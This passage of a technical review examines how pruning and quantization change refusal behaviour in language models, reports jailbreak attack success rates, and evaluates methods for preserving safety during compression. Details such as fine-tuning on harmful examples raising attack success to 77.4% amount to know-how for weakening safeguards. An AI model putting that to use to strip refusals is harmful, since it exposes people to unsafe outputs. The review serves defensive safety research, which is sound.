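Elluru and colleagues also tested whether pruning reduces refusals because it damages a few important components. To find these components, they ran the model on a harmful input, replaced one component's activations with those from a matched harmless input, and measured the effect on the scores of refusal words such as "Sorry" and compliant words such as "Sure". The projector, which converts images into a form the language model can process, ranked highest, followed by attention blocks in layers 13 to 16.

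With only the 30 highest-ranked components pruned to 50% sparsity, the model coherently refused 32.5% of the harmful inputs, compared with an average of 32.6% across ten random selections of the same size. Pruning the projector alone left refusals at 35.8%, although it had ranked first. Pruning the other 51 components reduced refusals to 27.7% and made 12.6% of answers incoherent, but that selection was also larger.

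Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on many components spread across the middle layers. The experiment only partly supports this, because Wanda removed the least important half of the weights in each component instead of switching the component off. A component could be necessary for refusal and still work with half its weights. The result does show that a high rank in this kind of test predicts poorly which components ordinary pruning will damage.

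The same problem appears with quantization. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, flagged the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization produced 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in the others. But this was also true in models that kept their refusals, so it did not help predict which models would lose them.

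### Two earlier audits

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) report the best-known favourable result in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They compressed three models with 13 billion weights each and measured eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. In the Llama 2 chat model, 4-bit quantization lowered none of the eight scores by more than 5 points, but pruning half the weights in the 2:4 pattern lowered at least three of them by more than that.

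These scores measure more than refusal, and a refusal counts as safe on the privacy tests but as a wrong answer on some classification tests. The 8-bit model looked fairer partly because it refused over half the questions on one fairness test. The ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ at 4 bits, mostly because the model became better at recognising immoral actions in prompts written to disguise them.

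Results were much worse at 3 bits, where GPTQ lowered the toxicity score by about 50 points but the MMLU exam score by only about 8. The 3-bit model answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, while less compressed versions answered 10% to 60%. Hong and colleagues think the 3-bit model had lost the ability to follow instructions, including the system prompt that told it to avoid toxic content. Some GPTQ scores also varied with the random sample of web text used for calibration, by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by up to 15 at 3 bits.

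In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists labelled the responses of four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 1,067 provocative questions. They rated 7.4% of the original's responses unsafe and 7.8% of those from a 4-bit version made with QUIK, a method that leaves the most sensitive parts of each matrix unrounded. A 2-bit version made with QUIP#, which replaces groups of weights with entries from a shared table, gave unsafe responses 13.5% of the time and garbled or repetitive ones 6.3% of the time.

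For the remaining versions, Kharinaev and colleagues used a judging model that agreed with the linguists 92% of the time. The safety ranking of the methods depended on the model being compressed. QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral 7B. In Llama, a 2-bit method called AQLM left 89.0% of responses safe, compared with 84.4% for QUIP# at 4 bits, so using fewer bits did not always make a model less safe.

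They also tried a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. As a check, they included a copy of Llama with its refusal direction removed. The linguists rated 37% of this copy's written responses unsafe, but it scored 73.9% on the multiple-choice test, the same as the original. A multiple-choice safety test can therefore miss a large rise in unsafe answers.

### Why the findings conflict

The table gives the change in safety, in percentage points, at 4 bits in several of these studies. A positive number means the compressed model was safer. Two rows come from Kaya, who compared quantized chat models with their originals in two separate tests. One used 400 jailbreak prompts, and the other used plain requests followed by the start of a compliant answer.

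| Study | Model | AWQ | Other 4-bit methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | −3.6 | QUIK +0.2, QUIP# −8.6 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral 7B | −1.7 | QUIK −8.4, QUIP# −5.3 |
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 | GPTQ −20.9 |
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B | −1.0 | GPTQ +5.2, simple rounding +10.3 |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5 3B (supplied start) | −4.8 | simple rounding −6.2 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | +3.7 | simple rounding −4.3 |

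The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of requests. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests from AdvBench, while Kaya's Llama results come from jailbreaks. The difficulty of the questions also matters. Kharinaev and colleagues found that AWQ lowered Llama's score by 3.6 points on one set of questions but only 0.6 points on an older, easier set.

Measured rates also depend on how answers are judged. Kadadekar measured one compressed Mistral model's refusal rate with both phrase matching and a judging model, and the results differed by 65 percentage points. Kaya's judging model counted 21.1% of Qwen2.5's answers as harmful, while human labels gave 38.3%, largely because many answers were cut off just as the model began to comply. Estimates of the increase in harmful answers after quantization ranged from 6.2 percentage points with the judging model to 19.4 with human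 labels.

Compression may also weaken refusal more in smaller models. In Kadadekar's study, AWQ and GPTQ cut refusals by 62 and 68 points in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, by 21 to 23 points in the 3-billion version, and by 12 to 16 points in Mistral 7B. Hong and colleagues found only small losses in a model with 13 billion weights, which fits this pattern, but the studies used different tests. These audits leave open how compression affects refusal in languages other than English.

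Other results point the other way. *Compressed but Compromised?* (2025) found that pruning 10% to 30% of the weights or quantizing to as few as 4 bits made models more resistant to jailbreaks. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures, which set how randomly a model picks words. Kaya cites their study among those that found either little change at 4 bits or, in some models, more refusals.

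### The pattern of the rounding error

Kaya tested whether refusal responds to the size of the rounding error or to its exact pattern. If $Q(W)$ is the quantized version of a matrix $W$, the rounding error is $E=Q(W)-W$. Kaya built full-precision models with weights

$$W+aE$$

so that $a=1$ reproduces the quantized model and $a=-1$ reverses every error. Other models received errors of the same overall size, made either by shuffling the entries of $E$ within small groups or by drawing random noise.

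Simple rounding had lowered Llama 3.2's compliance with jailbreaks by 10.3 points. Shuffled and random errors changed compliance by up to 7 points in either direction, but the average change was only −1.1 points. Reversing the real error raised compliance by an estimated 3.7 points, though this result was not significant by itself. As $a$ increased from −1 to 2, compliance fell almost in a straight line. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern in the other direction, becoming more compliant as the error grew.

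This is what a first-order expansion predicts. If $R$ is the average refusal rate, treated as a smooth function of the weights, then

$$R(W+aE)-R(W)\approx a\sum_i\frac{\partial R}{\partial w_i}E_i$$

If the errors have random signs, the sum is zero on average, but any particular set of errors can make it positive or negative. Two quantization methods that use the same number of bits can therefore produce sums with opposite signs, because they round the same weights differently. The pattern does not hold perfectly, since the three shuffled versions of Llama's error alone gave about half the real effect on average.

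Even knowing the compression method isn't enough to predict how refusal will change. Kaya and Kadadekar both applied AWQ to Llama 3.2 3B, but with different software, and Kadadekar found a large loss of refusals where Kaya found almost no change in compliance. Results were most consistent for Q4_K_M, a common format for running models at home. It did not significantly shift either model in Kaya's tests, and it changed refusal by less than 3 points in all six of Kadadekar's models. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after further safety checks.

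### Whether developers test the version they release

Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that developers usually evaluate the full-precision model, and people assume the results apply to the compressed version, which hardly anyone retests. That assumption is unreliable even for a well-known compression method, because a particular rounding error can increase or decrease refusal.

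OpenAI's open-weight *gpt-oss* models are an exception. OpenAI post-trained them with the quantization in place and, according to their README, ran all its evaluations at the same precision. The README doesn't list the safety tests separately, but if "all" includes them, OpenAI ran them on the version it released.

A developer could train a model with quantization in place and still run the safety tests on a higher-precision copy. OpenAI's results also don't cover versions that other people make by converting the weights to another format. Each conversion introduces its own rounding error, and the person who makes it may have no safety tests to run.

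Ordinary quality checks are a poor substitute for such tests. Kadadekar found nine compressed models whose answers matched the reference texts about as well as before, or better, while refusals fell by at least 12 points. Kaya's Llama model with half the usual rounding error predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was 5.8 points lower. Kaya recommends using 8-bit versions where memory allows, since none of them showed a statistically significant change in behaviour after correction for multiple tests. Kaya also recommends comparing every 4-bit version with its original on the same requests.

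## Using safety scores to protect weights during compression

Some users can't run an 8-bit model because they only have enough memory for a 4-bit one. For them, a developer could keep the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and round the rest. If the scores identify the right weights, the compressed model should refuse the same requests as the original. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested this on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

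### How Critical Weight Protection chooses weights

The method compares a weight's average squared gradient on safety data with its average squared gradient on general data:

$$\mathrm{SafeScore}(\theta)=I_{\text{safe}}(\theta)-\beta\,I_{\text{gen}}(\theta),\qquad I(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}g_n(\theta)^2$$

The safety data come from AdvBench and the general data from Dolly. A second score does the same for fairness, using as its loss the difference between the model's losses on a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped ending to the same sentence. Al Hakim and colleagues add the two scores, keep the top-ranked weights at 16 bits, and round the others to 4 bits with AWQ. In the main experiments, they used 128 examples from each dataset, set $\beta$ to 1 and kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits.

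The score leaves out the size of the weight, which would be a flaw in a pruning score but makes sense for rounding. Deleting a weight changes it by its full size, whereas rounding changes it by at most half a step $\Delta$, however large the weight is. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, their average square is $\Delta^2/12$, and the expected second-order increase in the loss is

$$\tfrac12 H_{ii}\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{12}=\frac{H_{ii}\,\Delta^2}{24}$$

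Among weights that share a step, rounding those with the highest curvature should therefore do the most damage. The squared gradient estimates curvature with little compute. SNIP's score also depends on the weight's size, so with equal gradients it scores a weight of 0.8 forty times as high as a weight of 0.02, although rounding is expected to disturb both equally.

Like SNIP, the new score ignores sign, so it may also protect weights that work against refusal.

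### Quantization in English, Korean and Arabic

Before protecting any weights, Al Hakim and colleagues measured how ordinary quantization affects safety in three languages. They used MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each language, and had another model classify every answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or unrelated to the prompt). The table averages the changes, in percentage points, over three models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and two 4-bit quantization methods (AWQ and GPTQ).

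| Language | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Korean | −5.7 | +0.7 | +5.1 |
| Arabic | −6.5 | −2.0 | +8.5 |

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization harms safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English, but the share of safe answers fell more in those languages mostly because the models produced more invalid text. Llama accounts for much of this. Even before quantization, 58% of its Korean answers and 46% of its Arabic answers were invalid. Quantizing Llama with AWQ raised the invalid share in Arabic to 64% and cut the unsafe share from 21% to 11%.

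The results for Gemma and Qwen are better evidence of a loss of safety, at least in Korean. Their unsafe answers rose by an average of 3.5 points in Korean and 1.1 points in Arabic, and fell slightly in English.

### A protected model safer than the original

The table shows the share of safe answers on MultiJail before quantization, after AWQ, and after AWQ with 60% of the weights protected.

| Model | Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
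|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 7B | Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
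| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

Preserving weights can't explain the results for Llama. Perfect preservation would reproduce the original model, which gave safe answers to 15% of Korean prompts, while the compressed model gave safe answers to 66%. Only about 42% of the original's Korean answers were valid, so at least 24 of the 66 points must come from prompts that the original had answered with invalid text.

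It seems unlikely that partial rounding made the model safer by accident, though this is possible in principle. AWQ lowered the Korean figure by 5.6 points when it rounded every weight, while rounding only the unprotected 40% raised it by 50.9 points. If the effects add up, rounding the other 60% would have to lower the figure by 56.5 points, roughly cancelling the gain.

The versions may also have been run with different prompts or software settings. The results for ordinary instructions also suggest that something besides preservation was involved. Llama's answers beat those of an older reference model 66.8% of the time before quantization, 72.1% after AWQ and 74.4% with protection, but rounding weights shouldn't make a model better at following instructions. Al Hakim and colleagues could check for a difference in prompts or settings by running their procedure with all the weights kept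 at 16 bits, which should bring the Korean figure back to about 15%. It would also help to know how many of the protected model's answers were unsafe and how many were invalid. They report this breakdown only for the other versions.

### The memory cost of protection

If a share $k$ of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest use 4, the average is

$$16k+4(1-k)=4+12k$$

bits per weight. Keeping 60% gives 11.2 bits and keeping 20% gives 6.4, compared with 4 for plain quantization. In a model with 8 billion weights, each bit per weight takes up one gigabyte, so the three versions need about 11.2, 6.4 and 4 gigabytes. The file must also record which weights are at 16 bits, and a simple list of yes-or-no markers adds up to another gigabyte.

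Once more than a third of the weights are protected, the model is larger than an 8-bit one. An 8-bit model is also easier to run, because software has to separately handle protected weights that are scattered through a matrix. Al Hakim and colleagues describe their method as efficient but report no measurements of memory or speed.

The table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B on two English tests. Both measure attack success rate, so lower is safer. LLM.int8() is a common 8-bit quantization method.

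| Version | Bits per weight | Do-Not-Answer | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| LLM.int8() | about 8 | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| AWQ | 4 | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| New score, 60% protected | 11.2 | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| SNIP, 60% protected | 11.2 | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| New score, 40% protected | 8.8 | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| SNIP, 40% protected | 8.8 | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| New score, 20% protected | 6.4 | 4.8% | 6.7% |
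| SNIP, 20% protected | 6.4 | 3.4% | 9.3% |

AWQ hadn't made Llama less safe on either test, so protection had no safety loss to prevent. On HEx-PHI, results also improved slightly as the new score protected fewer weights, the opposite of what we would expect if protection were responsible.

### SNIP and random weights as comparisons

Al Hakim and colleagues say that their score outperforms SNIP. It did on HEx-PHI and the fairness tests, but SNIP did better on Do-Not-Answer at all three levels of protection. With 20% of the weights protected, about 20 of HEx-PHI's 300 prompts led to successful attacks with the new score, compared with 28 with SNIP. On Do-Not-Answer's 939 prompts, there were about 45 successful attacks with the new score and 32 with SNIP. Neither difference clearly exceeds the sampling error. The two scores were also designed for different goals, since the new one used both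 safety and fairness data and SNIP used only safety data.

The study has no control with randomly chosen weights. Protecting a random 60% would remove about 60% of the total squared rounding error, which might preserve much of the model's behaviour by itself. The closest experiment reversed the fairness score in Gemma, so the protected weights mattered for general text but not for fairness. A combined measure of fairness and language ability fell from 66.0 with plain AWQ to 64.9, compared with 66.8 for the original. This suggests the choice of weights has some effect on fairness, but it is one small difference in one model, and the experiment didn't test safety.

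### Repairing a quantized model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, repair the model after quantization instead. They give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, label the original's answer $y_w$ as better and the quantized model's answer $y_l$ as worse, and apply direct preference optimization (DPO). If $\pi_{Q_0}$ gives the probabilities of the quantized model before the repair and $\pi_Q$ those of the model during it, the loss is

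$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the model makes the original's answer more likely and its own earlier answer less likely. The labels require no human judgement, but they count the quantized model's answer as worse even when it is perfectly safe.

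The training changes only the weights with the highest SNIP scores. It recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps and rounds the changes to the same low precision as the rest of the model. In the 4-bit Llama 2 7B chat model, the results depended on the share of weights that could change:

| Share updated | Attack success rate | Processor hours | Conversation score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
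| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0% | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

The jump to 42.2% occurred with no weights updated, so it shows only that the repair works and doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial. Updating every weight left the model at least as safe as updating only the flagged ones, and gave better conversations. Restricting the updates to the flagged 60% saved 0.9 hours of computing with almost no loss of safety, while restricting them to 20% saved 1.6 hours but left the model much less safe. Chen and colleagues again did not compare the flagged weights with random ones.

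Comparisons with DPO, an ordinary preference training method, suggest the same. After quantization with QLoRA, both Q-resafe and DPO brought the attack success rate to 2.4%, but Q-resafe took 1.2 hours and DPO took 3.8 hours.

The paper also tests a version without training, which keeps the flagged weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. This is the same idea as Critical Weight Protection. The default setting also flags 60% of the weights, which gives an average of 11.2 bits per weight. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama 2 with six settings for sampling its words. The average attack success rate was 24.6% for the original model, 36.4% after AWQ and 25.0% with protection. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 9.7%, 15.9% and 10.3%.

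These results look much more like preservation, because the protected models returned almost exactly to their original rates. However, 8-bit AWQ had raised Llama's rate to 34.6%, nearly as much as 4-bit AWQ did, even though its rounding steps are only a sixteenth as large. So something other than rounding error may have weakened refusals, and protection may have corrected that instead.

### Restoring weights in a pruned model

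Protection costs much less memory if it needs only a few thousand weights. Li and colleagues use Hierarchical Safety Realignment to restore weights that pruning has deleted from models that read images and text. Within the attention heads that matter most for safety, the method restores the weights in

$$\big(S^s(q)\cap S^u(p_{\max})\big)-S^u(p)$$

$S^u(p)$ contains the weights that pruning kept because they ranked in the top $p$% for utility. If $p$ is 50, $p_{\max}$ is 70 and $q$ is 35, the method restores weights that ranked outside the top 50% for utility but within the top 70%, and that also ranked in the top 35% for safety. The $p_{\max}$ limit excludes weights that contribute little to ordinary tasks.

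The table gives the average attack success rate on two sets of harmful inputs, with half the weights pruned by Wanda. The last column gives the share of the increase in this rate that was reversed by restoring weights.

| Model | Original | Pruned | Restored | Increase reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% |
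| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% |

In Qwen2.5-VL, the method restored about two in every million pruned weights, or fewer than 10,000. Restoring so few weights reversed a quarter of the increase, which is the strongest evidence in these studies that safety scores can find useful weights. But most of the lost safety didn't return, and some of the gains are tiny. In the LLaVA model with Llama 3, restoring weights changed about seven answers out of nearly 1,000.

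The 104% for the Mistral model is also the best result from several settings that Li and colleagues tried on the same tests. Widening the safety list from the top 35% to the top 50% gave an attack success rate of 16.0% and reversed only 54% of the increase. They suggest that some of the additional weights work against safety.

Restoring whole heads took 18 to 650 times as many weights and gave slightly worse results, but the difference was only one or two answers out of 500. Li and colleagues didn't try restoring random weights in the same heads, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the weight scores and how much from the choice of heads.

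A small test on text-only models used 100 AdvBench requests. Pruning raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 4% to 23%, and restoring weights lowered it to 19%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 0% to 6% after pruning and fell to 4% after restoration. Restoration adds almost nothing to a model's size, but it breaks the 2:4 pattern wherever it puts a third weight back into a group of four.

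### A contrastive loss for quantization

Two other methods change how quantization chooses its settings and don't select individual weights. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, quantize both weights and activations to 4 bits. Like several earlier methods, theirs multiplies the weights by a matrix $T$ and the inputs by its inverse before rounding:

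$$WX=(WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

This leaves the output unchanged at full precision but can make both factors easier to round. Existing methods choose $T$ to keep the quantized model's outputs close to the original's. Wee and colleagues also push them away from those of the base model, the version before instruction and safety training. If $p_{FT}$, $p_{PT}$ and $p_Q$ are the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained, base and quantized models, the loss is

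$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{FT}\,\|\,p_Q)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{PT}\,\|\,p_Q)$$

where KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The first term uses the 500 tokens that the safety-trained model considers most likely, and the second uses the 500 on which it differs most from the base model. The best results came with $\alpha=0.75$.

The loss rewards the quantized model for becoming more cautious than the safety-trained one, although the limited form of $T$ restricts how far it can go. The paper incorrectly argues that, over the whole vocabulary and with $\alpha=1$, the loss is lowest when the two models match. Suppose the only possible first words are "Sorry" and "Sure". The safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives 0.2 and 0.8. With $\alpha=0.75$, a quantized model that matches the safety-trained one has a loss of −1.02, while one that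 gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.99 has a lower loss of −2.24. The loss keeps falling as "Sure" becomes less likely, and the same happens with $\alpha=1$.

Wee and colleagues measured safety mainly with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. OSTQuant is the method they built on.

| Model | Base model | Safety-trained model | OSTQuant, 4-bit | Contrastive loss, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3% | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
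| Llama 2 7B | 42.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The gain is convincing only for Llama 3.1, and even then it depends on the settings. When the researchers varied the number of tokens in the second term from 5 to 1,000, the score ranged from 57.0% to 60.1%. SafetyBench tests whether a model recognises safe choices, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Kharinaev and colleagues found that such a test can completely miss the removal of refusals. However, Wee and colleagues report that their version of Qwen2 also resisted AdvBench attacks better than the other 4-bit versions.

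Quantizing Llama 2 7B with this method took about 26 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and the finished model is no larger or slower. The method requires the base model, which developers don't always release. Its calibration data are 128 Wikipedia passages with no safety examples, so the largest differences between the base and safety-trained models on this text probably have more to do with style than with refusal.

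### Quantization that repairs fine-tuning

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair a different kind of damage, the loss of refusals during fine-tuning. They train a probe on each layer of the original model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They then quantize the fine-tuned model and adjust two kinds of settings, which rescale the activations and limit the range of the weights. For harmless examples, the loss keeps each layer's output close to its value before quantization. For harmful ones it is

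$$\lambda\log\!\left(1+e^{-(u\cdot\hat h+b)}\right)$$

where $\hat h$ is the quantized activation, $u$ and $b$ come from the probe, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The loss falls as the activation moves further to the side that the probe classifies as harmful.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on Alpaca data in which 10% of the examples were harmful, then quantized them to 8 bits. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer. The third column gives the results for the best of the other defences they tested.

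| Model | Fine-tuned | Best other defence | Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2% | 15.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% | 11.7% | 5.8% |

Llama's accuracy on the MMLU exam fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. The repair took 1.4 processor hours and 7 gigabytes of memory, or about 40 minutes on a faster consumer card. At 4 bits for both weights and activations, the share of harmful answers was even lower, at 2.9%, but MMLU accuracy dropped to 28.4% and the text became less coherent, so Tan and colleagues treat the 2.9% as meaningless.

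A probe normally provides only predictive evidence, but here a change aimed at the probe's boundary also changed the model's behaviour. Tan and colleagues don't report whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests. This is a likely side effect because a harmless request that resembles a harmful one may move in the same direction.

### Safety examples in the calibration data

Adding refusals to the calibration data would be simpler than any of these methods. Many quantization methods choose their settings to minimise the error in each layer's output on the calibration texts. If a share $s$ of those texts concerns safety, the error to minimise becomes

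$$(1-s)\,E_{\text{general}}+s\,E_{\text{safety}}$$

The method then works to keep errors small on refusals, and the developer doesn't need to find particular weights or store any of them at 16 bits.

None of the five studies compares this approach with protecting flagged weights, so they don't show that localization is better. The closest evidence is from Q-realign, where Tan and colleagues raised the share of harmful examples in the calibration data from 50% to 75%. Harmful answers fell from 15.8% to 8.7%, and accuracy hardly changed. With only harmful examples, the model's text became incoherent. But these examples affected the model through the special loss, and they might do much less in ordinary quantization. In Dhoka and colleagues' experiments, the pruned models lost many refusals even though a sixth of the calibration examples came from a safety dataset.

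Examples matter most when the compression method also trains on them, because they can then make the model less safe. Chen and colleagues quantized Llama 2 to 4 bits with AQLM, which includes some fine-tuning. The attack success rate was 18.5% with ten harmless examples and 77.4% with ten harmful requests and compliant answers. A developer who adds harmful requests to the data for such a method therefore has to pair them with refusals.

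A fair comparison would use compressed models of the same size. At an average of 6.4 bits per weight, for example, researchers could compare protecting the flagged 20% of weights, protecting a random 20%, and rounding all the weights to about 6 bits with refusals in the calibration data. They would need to test all three versions on harmful and harmless requests and count incoherent answers separately.
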